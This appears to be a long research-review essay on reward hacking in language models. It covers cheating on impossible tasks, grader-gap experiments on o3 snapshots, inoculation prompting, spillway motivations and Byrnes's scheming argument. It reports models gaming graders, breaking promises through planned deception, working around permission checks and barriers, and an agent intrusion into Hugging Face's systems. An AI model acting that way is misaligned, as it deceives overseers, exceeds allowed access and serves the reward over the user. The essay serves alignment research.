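More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more or less honest, though it should reduce cheating if models cheat on impulse. The researchers also tested the same models with different amounts of reasoning. All six models they compared cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model cheated less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning at all.

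### What an explicit prohibition achieves

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then told the models not to use the particular trick available in each setting. This reduced cheating in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely cheated anyway. Cheating almost disappeared in the sales setting, but the instruction made much less difference in the programming settings, which are most similar to METR's tasks.

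These prohibitions were also unusually specific. A user has to think of a trick before forbidding it, and real work may allow hundreds of them. General instructions not to cheat, like the ones METR used, avoid this problem but leave the model to decide what counts as cheating.

Giving the model an alternative to cheating can also help. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't complete, the rate of invented answers for the empty file fell below 3% in every model except xAI's Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. Giving models a command to abandon a programming problem was less effective. Across these settings, such options greatly reduced cheating by the OpenAI and xAI models, but the other models cheated just as much or slightly more.

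Companies now run similar tests before they release a model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of results that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives the rate of cheating on tasks that no one could complete honestly. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives the rate of unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, in simulated office work. In that test, the added instruction was a policy on when the model must stop and get the user's approval.

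| Model and test | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible computer-use tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, office work | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, office work | 3.4% | 3.0% |

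The instruction reduced cheating in five of the six rows. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more on computer-use tasks when told not to, though the difference may be chance. Claude Mythos Preview responded to the prohibition much more than Opus 4.6 did, but it still cheated on a fifth of the impossible coding tasks.

Impossible tasks are a severe test because a model that obeys has to report failure. The office tasks could always be completed safely while following the policy. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra without the policy did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with it. The changes OpenAI made between the two models therefore had a larger effect than the written policy, but OpenAI changed too many things at once for outsiders to tell which ones mattered.

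### Newer models break fewer rules

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while pursuing a benchmark score. OpenAI later built a test from some of that benchmark's hardest problems and added a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target. Without production safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on this kind of trap, but had penalized it for cheating and unauthorized actions on other tasks during training.

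Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to everyday work. Partway through a professional task, the model runs into a barrier, such as a message denying it access to a file, and is supposed to respect it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote this test after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned the right response from it. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and the test left out safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

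A drop from 64% to 19% in a more capable model is good evidence that better performance doesn't have to come with less obedience. But it doesn't show that rewards for task scores have become harmless, because Astra's training also included work on OpenAI's written principles and penalties for breaking rules, which may have outweighed a continuing push toward disobedience. The model still tried to get past something it should have respected in nearly one attempt in five.

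The remaining failures mostly look like excessive commitment to the task. When OpenAI simulated using Astra for its own employees' programming work, serious misbehavior was rare, and about 53% less common than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Misbehavior in such work generally came from being too eager to finish and assuming that anything not clearly forbidden was allowed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a similar pattern. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored cases, it worked around a safety check or permission control to complete the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

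An agent like this is following one instruction at the expense of another. For example, it may fix a program as asked but switch off a permission check while doing so. Training that rewards only the fix would produce this behavior even if the agent had no aim of its own, because respecting the permission check never earned a reward and sometimes prevented the agent from earning one.

A low cheating rate is also only as informative as the test that produced it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported tentative results from a new benchmark on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 sometimes misdescribed its solutions, which made the cheating look like a grading error on a first reading. In one setting, adding a single line saying that the environment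 was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut its cheating from 34% to 7%.

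## Measuring whether models serve the user or the grader

In the odd-number example, a late training snapshot of OpenAI's o3 returned 4 because a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. If the note had favored odd numbers, the snapshot would presumably have returned something like 7, as an obedient model would.

If the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, even a thousand passed tests wouldn't show whether a model is obedient or reward-seeking, because both kinds of model would pass them all. A single test can provide evidence if the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. If obedient models side with the user 90% of the time and reward-seeking ones 20% of the time, one choice in the user's favor multiplies the odds that the model is obedient rather than reward-seeking by 4.5.

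However, a capable model that serves the grader may recognize such a test and side with the user because it expects the people running the test to reward that. The test would then fail to distinguish it from a model that serves the user.

### Why a note in the prompt isn't enough

One approach that takes little effort is to read what a model writes while it reasons. In a transcript from OpenAI, a model deciding whether to falsify a log wrote that another language model might be scoring how believable its answer was, or that the score might depend on certain keywords. It called the same setting both an evaluation and a training environment. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, and that long speculation like this often has no clear connection to what the model does.

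They also stated the conflict in the prompt. They added a note to simple Python exercises saying that the grader preferred one coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. Then they swapped the preferences and checked whether the model's style changed. Both an early and a late snapshot of o3 leaned toward the grader's stated preference wherever the note appeared, so this method can detect reward-seeking.

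The test couldn't establish which snapshot favored the grader more overall. The early snapshot did so more strongly when the note was in the system or developer message. When the note was in the user's message, the late snapshot favored the grader over users more strongly (69 points to 56), and the two were about equal in favoring it over leadership. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a clearer trend in a different test, where a model increasingly favored hints about reward over direct instructions as training went on.

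Results from prompts can also change for trivial reasons. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, leaned toward the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. After the researchers added one line naming the task "subtle_bug", it leaned slightly the other way in both. One transcript includes the possibility that "this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI".

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

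Højmark and colleagues' main method therefore keeps the conflict out of the prompt and trains the belief into the model. Their first tests use choices with no right answer, such as how to build a list in Python. A programmer can write one compact line, a *list comprehension*, or spell out a loop:

```
squares = [n * n for n in numbers]

squares = []
for n in numbers:
    squares.append(n * n)
```

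The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and textbook pages, set in a fictional world where OpenAI's automated code graders reward comprehensions. It writes as many again in which users prefer loops.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the tested model on all of these documents, simply by training it to predict the text.
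3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, with no mention of anybody's preference, and the researchers count how often each one writes comprehensions.

The documents describe only what each party likes. If they described AI models writing comprehensions to please graders, a copy might simply imitate those models.

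An earlier version of the method failed because it taught the model only one party's preference at a time. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European regulation that favored comprehensions. The model inferred that leadership must want to comply with the regulation, and wrote comprehensions to please leadership. Similarly, a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions might infer that users like them too. Giving the two parties opposite preferences prevents this inference.

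### What the grader gap measures

Write $f$ for a feature such as comprehensions and $\neg f$ for its opposite, $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the other party. Højmark and colleagues define

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the feature appears when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't. The second is how often it appears when their preferences are reversed.

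A simple model shows what this picks up. Suppose an AI follows the grader's preference in a fraction $g$ of its answers and the user's in a fraction $u$. In the rest it falls back on habit, which produces comprehensions at some rate $b$. The two rates are then $g + (1-g-u)b$ and $u + (1-g-u)b$, and subtracting them leaves $g - u$. The habit cancels out. With invented numbers and $b = 50\%$:

| Model | Comprehensions when only the grader wants them | Comprehensions when only the user wants them | Grader gap |
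|---|---|---|---|
| Grader-follower ($g = 70\%$, $u = 10\%$) | 80% | 20% | +60 points |
| User-follower ($g = 10\%$, $u = 70\%$) | 20% | 80% | −60 points |
| Follows neither | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Follows each 40% of the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The last two rows show that the gap can't distinguish a model that ignores both parties from one that follows them equally, because both can produce a gap of zero.

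Real habits may not cancel so neatly, because a model that already writes comprehensions 95% of the time can't raise that rate much. The researchers therefore compare log-odds when averaging over many tasks. Suppose a belief about the grader shifts the log-odds by 1 in either direction, so the gap in log-odds is always 2. A model that starts at 50% would move to 73% or 27%, a gap of 46 percentage points, while one that starts at 95% would move to about 98% or 87%, a gap of only 11.

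### Models with known loyalties

A method like this could wrongly find that every model favors the grader. To check, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and ran the whole procedure on each. On short Python tasks, every copy favored the party it was trained to please. The copy trained to please the grader, for example, favored the grader over users by 81 points.

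On three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly toward the grader on average, when it should have leaned toward users. The researchers attribute this to the copy having learned its loyalty least well of the three. When asked directly whom it served, it named users 82% of the time, while the other two named the party they were trained to please 99% and 94% of the time. The original gpt-oss-120b also leaned toward the grader, and training moved the copy toward users. This suggests that the gap is more reliable for comparing a model before and after training than for deciding whether a model favors the user or the grader.

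For a more independent check, Højmark and colleagues tested two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood had trained them with rewards for passing unit tests, and they had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues averaged each model's gap on comprehensions across three comparisons, which set the grader against users, leadership and the fictional European law. The gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that this training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

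The documents didn't mention editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit tests would have had no reason to start writing lists the way a fictional grader likes them, so the training seems to have taught the model something broader about satisfying graders.

### o3 over the course of training

The main experiment used four snapshots of o3 from a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each snapshot to cover every pairing of the four parties in three coding styles and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

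On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest snapshots, whichever party the grader was paired against. The gaps in pairings without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less. If training had just made the model quicker to act on anything it had read, we would expect those gaps to grow too.

The gap between grader and users clearly grew on the short Python exercises. But on programming tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that it had grown.

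They then replaced coding style with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leadership that demands honesty, and the other set reversed this. In the test, the model needs a restricted file-editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor will grant access only if the model promises never to use the tool.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
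|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke promises about as often before reading the documents as after, so the documents didn't cause the behavior. It kept its promises when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, but believing that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty made almost no difference. In a hand-picked transcript, it recalled leadership's view, reasoned that an honest refusal would fail the grader's unit tests, and made the promise while planning to break it, a plan it described as "explicit deception".

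The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. An ordinary honesty test would have missed this pattern, because the late snapshot would have passed most of the time if it believed its testers were grading honesty.

### Could something else explain the growing gap?

The late snapshot mentioned the documents in its reasoning more often than the early one, so its gap might have grown because it remembered them better. Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison using only answers in which the model correctly recalled a party's preference and did not confuse any of the parties' preferences. The gap still grew on average. But on the ten task sets the researchers had added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early snapshot's answers, which left very little to compare.

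A harder problem is that the snapshots' written reasoning almost never mentioned anyone's preferences except the grader's. A model writing code is much more likely to think of a code grader than of an executive's strong views on quotation marks. In many of the coding-style tests, the model may therefore have been following the only preference it thought of, without weighing it against the user's. The researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but they haven't run that test. This objection applies less to the honesty results, because a promise to a supervisor appears in the conversation.

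The method also depends on models believing the documents. Automated checks of about 80,000 outputs, with people reviewing the most suspicious ones, found one case in which a model wondered whether the planted information was a red herring. But these checks can find only doubts that a model writes down, and future models may be better at spotting planted beliefs. If a new model shows no gap, that could mean it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to convince it.

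These snapshots also differ from the released o3, which had safety training. But the original gpt-oss-120b, a finished public model, had a 33-point gap on short Python tasks, so the tendency to favor the grader isn't confined to unfinished models. It is much less certain whether this tendency generally grows during training, since the evidence comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks.

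### Grader awareness in Claude

Anthropic looked for related signs inside its own models and reported them in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. *Grader awareness* means that the model internally represents that something will score its work. It is weaker than reward-seeking, since a student can know that a teacher will mark an essay and still write what they believe.

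To detect awareness of the grader, the researchers used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions. They applied it to 50 randomly chosen points in each training transcript, and another model judged the results. Most of the awareness was what Anthropic calls nominal, meaning the model only registered that a grader exists. Some was exploitative, meaning the model considered how its actions would look to the grader. Almost none of it appeared in the model's written reasoning.

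Nominal and exploitative awareness were both more common in programming tasks that Anthropic considered at high risk of teaching a model to exploit an AI grader. On those tasks, both increased during training, and nominal awareness increased more. The translation tool's output sometimes includes fabricated details, so the researchers also measured how closely the model's activity resembled its activity on sentences about grading. The results broadly matched those from the first measure.

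They then intervened. Write $h$ for the network's activity at some point and $v$ for the difference between its activity on a sentence about writing code for a grader and on one simply about writing code. In outline, the researchers replaced $h$ with

$$h' = h - \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ is small enough not to garble the output. With its representation of the grader weakened, the model earned less reward for its behavior. It also less often labeled minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct or announced that it was following the user's instructions.

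The last of these habits shows that judging obedience from a transcript can mislead, because some of those announcements were apparently meant for the grader. The code itself changed little, though, so this experiment doesn't show that the model was ignoring its users.

The model showed little grader awareness in transcripts of Anthropic staff using it, so habits that depend on that awareness might fade outside training. But when the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common while awareness fell only modestly. Something else about the training prompts must also contribute to the habits.

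Anthropic saw no sign that grader awareness was seriously harming the model's alignment. It hadn't tried the opposite intervention, strengthening the representation of the grader to see whether the model would cheat more. All of these measurements come from a version of the model that differed in important ways from the one Anthropic released.

### Turner's reply

In a later essay, Alex Turner classifies recent cheating as specification gaming and blames the confusion on the term "reward hacking". People use it both for a model that hardcodes the expected answers to a unit test and for one that overwrites its reward function to get a higher score. Nearly all observed cheating is of the first kind, while his 2022 argument was about the second.

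He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step toward editing its own reward function. Claude edited it in 8 of 33,000 trials. He also warns against taking a model's reasoning literally. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might value reward for its own sake, but it might also want reward as a means to something else, use the word loosely to mean doing well, or repeat what it has read about AI.

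DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, fits his account. According to *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, it learned during training to give a final answer even when it had no idea what the answer was, and this never seemed to involve guessing at the reward. A habit of always writing an answer would be enough to explain this. Similar habits could also explain much of the cheating that METR and others have recorded, at least where nothing shows the model reasoning about a grader.

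Højmark and colleagues' results bear on Turner's claim, but not all in the same way. Following a grader's taste in quotation marks doesn't hurt the user, because the program still works. In the promise test, completing the task also earned the grader's reward, and the model gave up honesty. Unlike these two experiments, the odd-number request made the model choose between the task and the reward, and the snapshot chose the reward.

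That still falls short of what Turner says would prove him wrong. He asks for a model that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, as a result of ordinary training. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, including the odd-number request, the o3 snapshots took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts. Turner also requires that the model try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. This condition is demanding, because a model could ignore every user in favor of its grader without meeting it.

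The result from Redwood's models is harder to reconcile with Turner's view. He is right that gaming a test differs from wanting reward, but training a model to game tests made it much more responsive to what it believed graders wanted. Cheating may therefore be some evidence of reward-seeking, at least in models whose training has rewarded a lot of cheating. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any tendency to pursue it. He still predicts that reward-seeking won't arise spontaneously.

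### Reward for its own sake, or as a means

The grader gap can't distinguish a model that values approval in itself from one that wants it to protect some other goal. If a grader could no longer affect them, the first model would still seek approval, but the second would no longer have a reason to.

The odd-number answer is weak evidence of the first kind. A model with a secret long-term goal would be unlikely to expose itself for such a small gain if it expected consequences, but the o3 snapshot had received no training that penalized looking disobedient. It may well have had no reason to expect consequences for returning 4.

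The contrastive method might extend to this question. One copy of a model would read documents in which developers use the grader's scores to update the model, and the other would read documents in which they discard the scores. A model that wants approval only to avoid being changed should stop following the grader in the second case. A model that keeps following the grader might value approval for its own sake, or might just have learned a habit of pleasing graders that persists without a reason.

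## Training methods aimed at the motive for obeying

A coded reward will sometimes score cheating as success, and a better checker only makes this rarer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a model on a faulty reward without giving it a worse motive. The easiest method is to change a sentence in the prompt and keep the reward the same.

### Permission to cheat

On a programming task with a weak checker, a model can pass by ending its program with `sys.exit(0)` before any test runs. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds a sentence permitting or requesting such tricks to the training prompt. The model cheats, is rewarded, and is updated as usual. The developer removes the sentence after training.

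Anthropic tried inoculation prompting because models that learned to cheat in training also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, which nobody had rewarded. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct is called *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) observed it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, after giving models information about several cheats and then training them on Anthropic's own programming tasks. Inoculation prompting reduced it by 75–90% in tests that left out the permission to cheat, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Safety training with human feedback removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models worked as agents.

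*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar benefit in Llama-3.3-70B. The study used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a colleague for misconduct. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models also learned to cheat, but scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

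Another attempt to reproduce Anthropic's result was inconclusive. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes training several open models that learned to cheat reliably but became misaligned only in some tests. The prompt that asked for cheating produced the highest average misalignment, but Golechha and colleagues agreed in a discussion of the work that the low rates and wide error bars made this difference hard to interpret.

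In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied the method in a simpler kind of training, where a model copies example answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, half in Spanish and half in French, and the model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French. They also trained models on insecure code, on reward hacking and on odd tastes in art and music, all of which caused some emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code.

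In reinforcement learning, permission to cheat encourages the model to try more cheats. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) propose a variant called *recontextualization*, which Dubiński and colleagues summarize. The model answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, and the update then treats the answer as if the prompt had allowed it. Training on honest answers therefore teaches the model to resist cheating even when it has permission, while any cheats that still occur are treated as permitted behavior.

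### Why one sentence can matter so much

The basic policy-gradient update multiplies the reward by a direction that depends on the network's inputs, including the prompt. Adding a sentence to the prompt can therefore change what an update strengthens, even if the reward stays the same.

To see how, write a model's log-odds of cheating as

$$z = b + wx$$

where $b$ is its general tendency to cheat and $x$ is 1 if the training prompt contains a certain sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose $b$ starts at −3, so that the model cheats about 5% of the time without the sentence. The tasks are impossible to do honestly, so only cheating earns a reward. Each rewarded cheat moves the parameters by a multiple of $(1, x)$. With the sentence present, $b$ and $w$ therefore rise by equal amounts. Training stops when the model cheats 95% of the time, at $z = 3$.

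With no sentence, $b$ has to rise by 6 on its own. With a sentence that initially has no effect, $b$ and $w$ share the work and rise by 3 each. If the sentence already makes the model likely to cheat, there is less left to learn:

| Sentence in the training prompt | Initial $w$ | Cheating at the start of training | Cheating afterwards, without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 95% |
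| Irrelevant | 0 | 5% | 50% |
| General permission | 4 | 73% | 12% |
| Instructions for the exact cheat | 6 | 95% | 5% |

With these invented numbers, all four models cheat 95% of the time under their own training prompt, but they differ in how much of the cheating has become part of their general behavior. If $b$ also reflects something broader, such as a willingness to act against the user, a smaller rise in $b$ would do less damage to the model's other behavior.

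### Rival explanations

Tan and colleagues argue, roughly, that an inoculation prompt makes the training data less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. They tested this with a placebo that resembled a working inoculation prompt but didn't mention that the code contained errors. The placebo failed to prevent emergent misalignment. In another experiment, they taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. The inoculation prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, although a similar experiment with "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

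An older explanation, more directly about obedience, is that a model learns to disobey if it cheats after being told not to, but learns to follow instructions if it cheats on request. In a comment on the post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of a parallel project on the method wrote that this had been the original theory but probably wasn't how the method worked. The commenter thought the prompt instead makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona.

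Inoculation prompting might work with any fixed sentence, because a model can learn to behave one way when it sees the sentence and another way when it doesn't. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found some support for this. In some experiments, irrelevant sentences suppressed a learned trait partly or completely. Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of ways often weakened its effect, as expected if the exact wording had become a cue. But results varied between setups, and in one, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts describing the unwanted trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebos did, so the prompts' meaning matters too.

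The strongest evidence against the obedience explanation comes from a method that uses no instruction. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train a small set of removable weights to produce the unwanted trait. They attach and freeze these weights, train a second set on data that contains both wanted and unwanted traits, and then discard the first set. The model ends up with less of the unwanted trait, even though nobody told it that the trait was acceptable.

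In one experiment, the training answers were in French and encoded with a cipher. No prompt could make the model use a cipher it didn't know, so inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. When the removable weights supplied the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning to encode its answers.

These results favor the explanation that something temporary accounts for the bad behavior, so the permanent weights don't have to. Obedience may still contribute in reinforcement learning, where a model acts on the permission and reasons about it. The adapter experiments and Riché and Warncke's experiments all trained models on example answers instead.

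### The cheating can come back

In the small model above, putting the training sentence back raises cheating to 95%. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models also cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training sentence and almost never without it. Cheating is more worrying when it follows requests that don't ask for it, because a model that cheats when asked is at least obeying the user.

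Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those examples. The researchers then inoculated it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the inoculation prompt. They also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", because the words this instruction shared with the inoculation prompt affected them more than the word "never".

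Training closer to Anthropic's seems to reduce the problem. After GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment in 11.6% of its responses, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, but neither change removed the effect. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning.

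In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English inoculation prompt with a new token that users can't type. They teach a frozen model the token's meaning, use the token as the inoculation prompt during training, and remove it before release. After a Qwen model was trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English prompt made 32% of its answers misaligned under an ordinary version of inoculation prompting and 0.1% under theirs. The bad behavior was still there, since an attacker with access to the weights could bring much of it back in one of the three models tested and some in another.

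The token failed on sycophancy. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* notes that a model must both reject a false claim and supply the right answer, and finds that inoculation rarely produces genuine corrections. This suggests that discouraging a bad habit is easier than teaching the behavior that should replace it.

Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 still cheated on many impossible coding tasks, even when told not to. We have no version of the model trained without inoculation to compare it with, so we can't tell how much worse it would have been.

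### A harmless appetite for points

A developer could prepare the model's motives in advance instead of supplying an excuse in the prompt. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* starts from the possibility that faulty rewards will encourage cheating of some kind whatever we do. It proposes first giving the model a fairly harmless motive for cheating, as engineers build a spillway to carry excess water safely past a dam.

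The motive is a desire to score well on the current task, up to a fixed maximum, under whatever scoring rule the developer describes. In training, the score is the reward, so a model with this motive cheats when that is the only way to score well. In deployment, the developer tells the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Cheating then gains it nothing, so its other motives can determine its behavior.

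The model has to believe the promise, but developers often tell models false things in tests and training. Redwood therefore suggests reserving part of the prompt for statements that are always true.

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes a first test with Llama 3.3 70B. Each programming problem had one incorrect test, so an honest solution earned nothing. Before reinforcement learning, the model read documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 that has the spillway motive. It then trained on 200 examples in which PRISM-4, not yet promised full marks, reasons its way to a cheat. The researchers compared the results with inoculation prompting:

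| Method | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| Spillway documents only | about 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | about 50% |
| Spillway documents and 200 examples | about 10% |
| Inoculation prompt describing the exact cheat | about 0% |

The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favors the spillway, because the inoculated models got no preparation before reinforcement learning. The 200 examples also contained the same kind of cheat that the later training rewarded. A developer who knew which cheat to expect could often detect and penalize it instead.

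The examples may have worked for the same reason as a strong inoculation prompt. After seeing them, the model already cheated about 40% of the time when it wasn't promised full marks, so it had less to learn from reinforcement learning. The researchers consider this explanation, but a few of their runs don't fit it. The model also hadn't learned quite the intended motive, since it cheated even on simple tasks with correct tests, where an honest answer would have earned full marks.

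All the training tasks were flawed, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would keep useful skills once it stopped caring about points. Redwood worries that such a model might try less hard. A model that wants points could also behave well throughout its safety training just to earn them, and never acquire the better motives meant to replace that desire.

I think the proposal's main weakness as a route to obedience is that promising full marks removes one reason to ignore the user, but the model still needs a reason to do what the user asks. The spillway would also deliberately increase the grader gap, so developers would have to repeat that test after promising full marks.

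### Training on written principles

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on model behavior describe possible motives for following instructions, which a coded reward does not provide. Developers can train a model on texts that discuss these motives or on answers that reflect them, and can have a grader score the model's answers by how well they reflect them. Developers hope that a model that has learned why it should respect a user's wishes will do so in situations that no example covered.

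Training a model on documents can affect what it learns from later training. Jose and Stastny describe an experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), who trained models on documents linking unrelated traits, such as pro-American values and a taste for certain cheeses. When they then trained a model to show one trait, it tended to show the other as well.

Jose and Stastny got a similar result with about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor learning to cheat had this effect alone.

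But their main experiment failed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 documents they had written, which presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model adopted this view, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. An inoculation prompt with much the same message had worked, but once this model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

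Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can easily create a new association but have trouble overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and general bad character that a model learns from ordinary text. A simpler reason may also contribute: an inoculation prompt is present only in training, so a model can tie its cheating to the prompt. A belief learned from documents is present all the time, so the model has nothing temporary to tie its cheating to.

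Companies train on principles at a much larger scale, so these results may understate what the method can do. Still, Jose and Stastny report that other studies found similar difficulties. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that the benefits of training on documents about alignment often disappeared after further training and didn't extend to more realistic tests. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) found no benefit from training on documents in addition to example conversations that followed a constitution.

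*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compares three models, two of which had been through pretraining designed to improve alignment. After training on harmful data, all three gave misaligned answers 6.6–7.3% of the time, so the alignment pretraining gave little visible protection. Strong inoculation prompts reduced the rate to 0.2–0.3% in all three.

The most encouraging evidence is from a finished product, GPT-6 Astra, which respected barriers much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even in a test that OpenAI wrote after Astra's training. But that training combined written principles with penalties for rule-breaking, and nobody has published a comparison that separates their effects. So there is good evidence that some combination of methods carries over to new situations, but much weaker evidence that the principles are responsible.

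Developers also can't rely on a model's own account of its principles, as Jose and Stastny's main experiment showed. A better test, repeated after each later stage of training, would put those principles in conflict with a reward.

### "Do not deceive" and "do not get caught"

Even with penalties for cheating, an agent can score higher by lying only when it won't be caught than by being honest, and written principles don't remove this limitation. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks on which it could falsely report that it has finished, and the grader would catch 95 of these lies. The agent loses a point for each lie the grader catches, gains a point for each lie the grader misses, and gets nothing for an honest report. An agent that always lies would score −90, an honest agent would score 0, and an agent that lies only when the grader will miss it would score 5.

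If the grader improves and misses only one lie, the selective liar still gains a point. This is the core of Byrnes's argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on an agent's outward behavior and its effects on the world. Nearly all rewards in current use are behaviorist, including reward models trained on human feedback. Such a reward gives an undetected lie the same score as the truth, so he expects a capable agent to learn not to get caught. He fears that the agent would eventually pretend to cooperate while waiting for a chance to escape control.

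Developers could set traps by giving the agent fake opportunities to misbehave and penalizing it for taking them. Byrnes compares such an agent to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes. The punishments taught him which escapes fail, but he still wants to leave and would probably go if a riot left the gates open. Byrnes supports using traps to check an agent's behavior but doesn't expect them to change what it wants.

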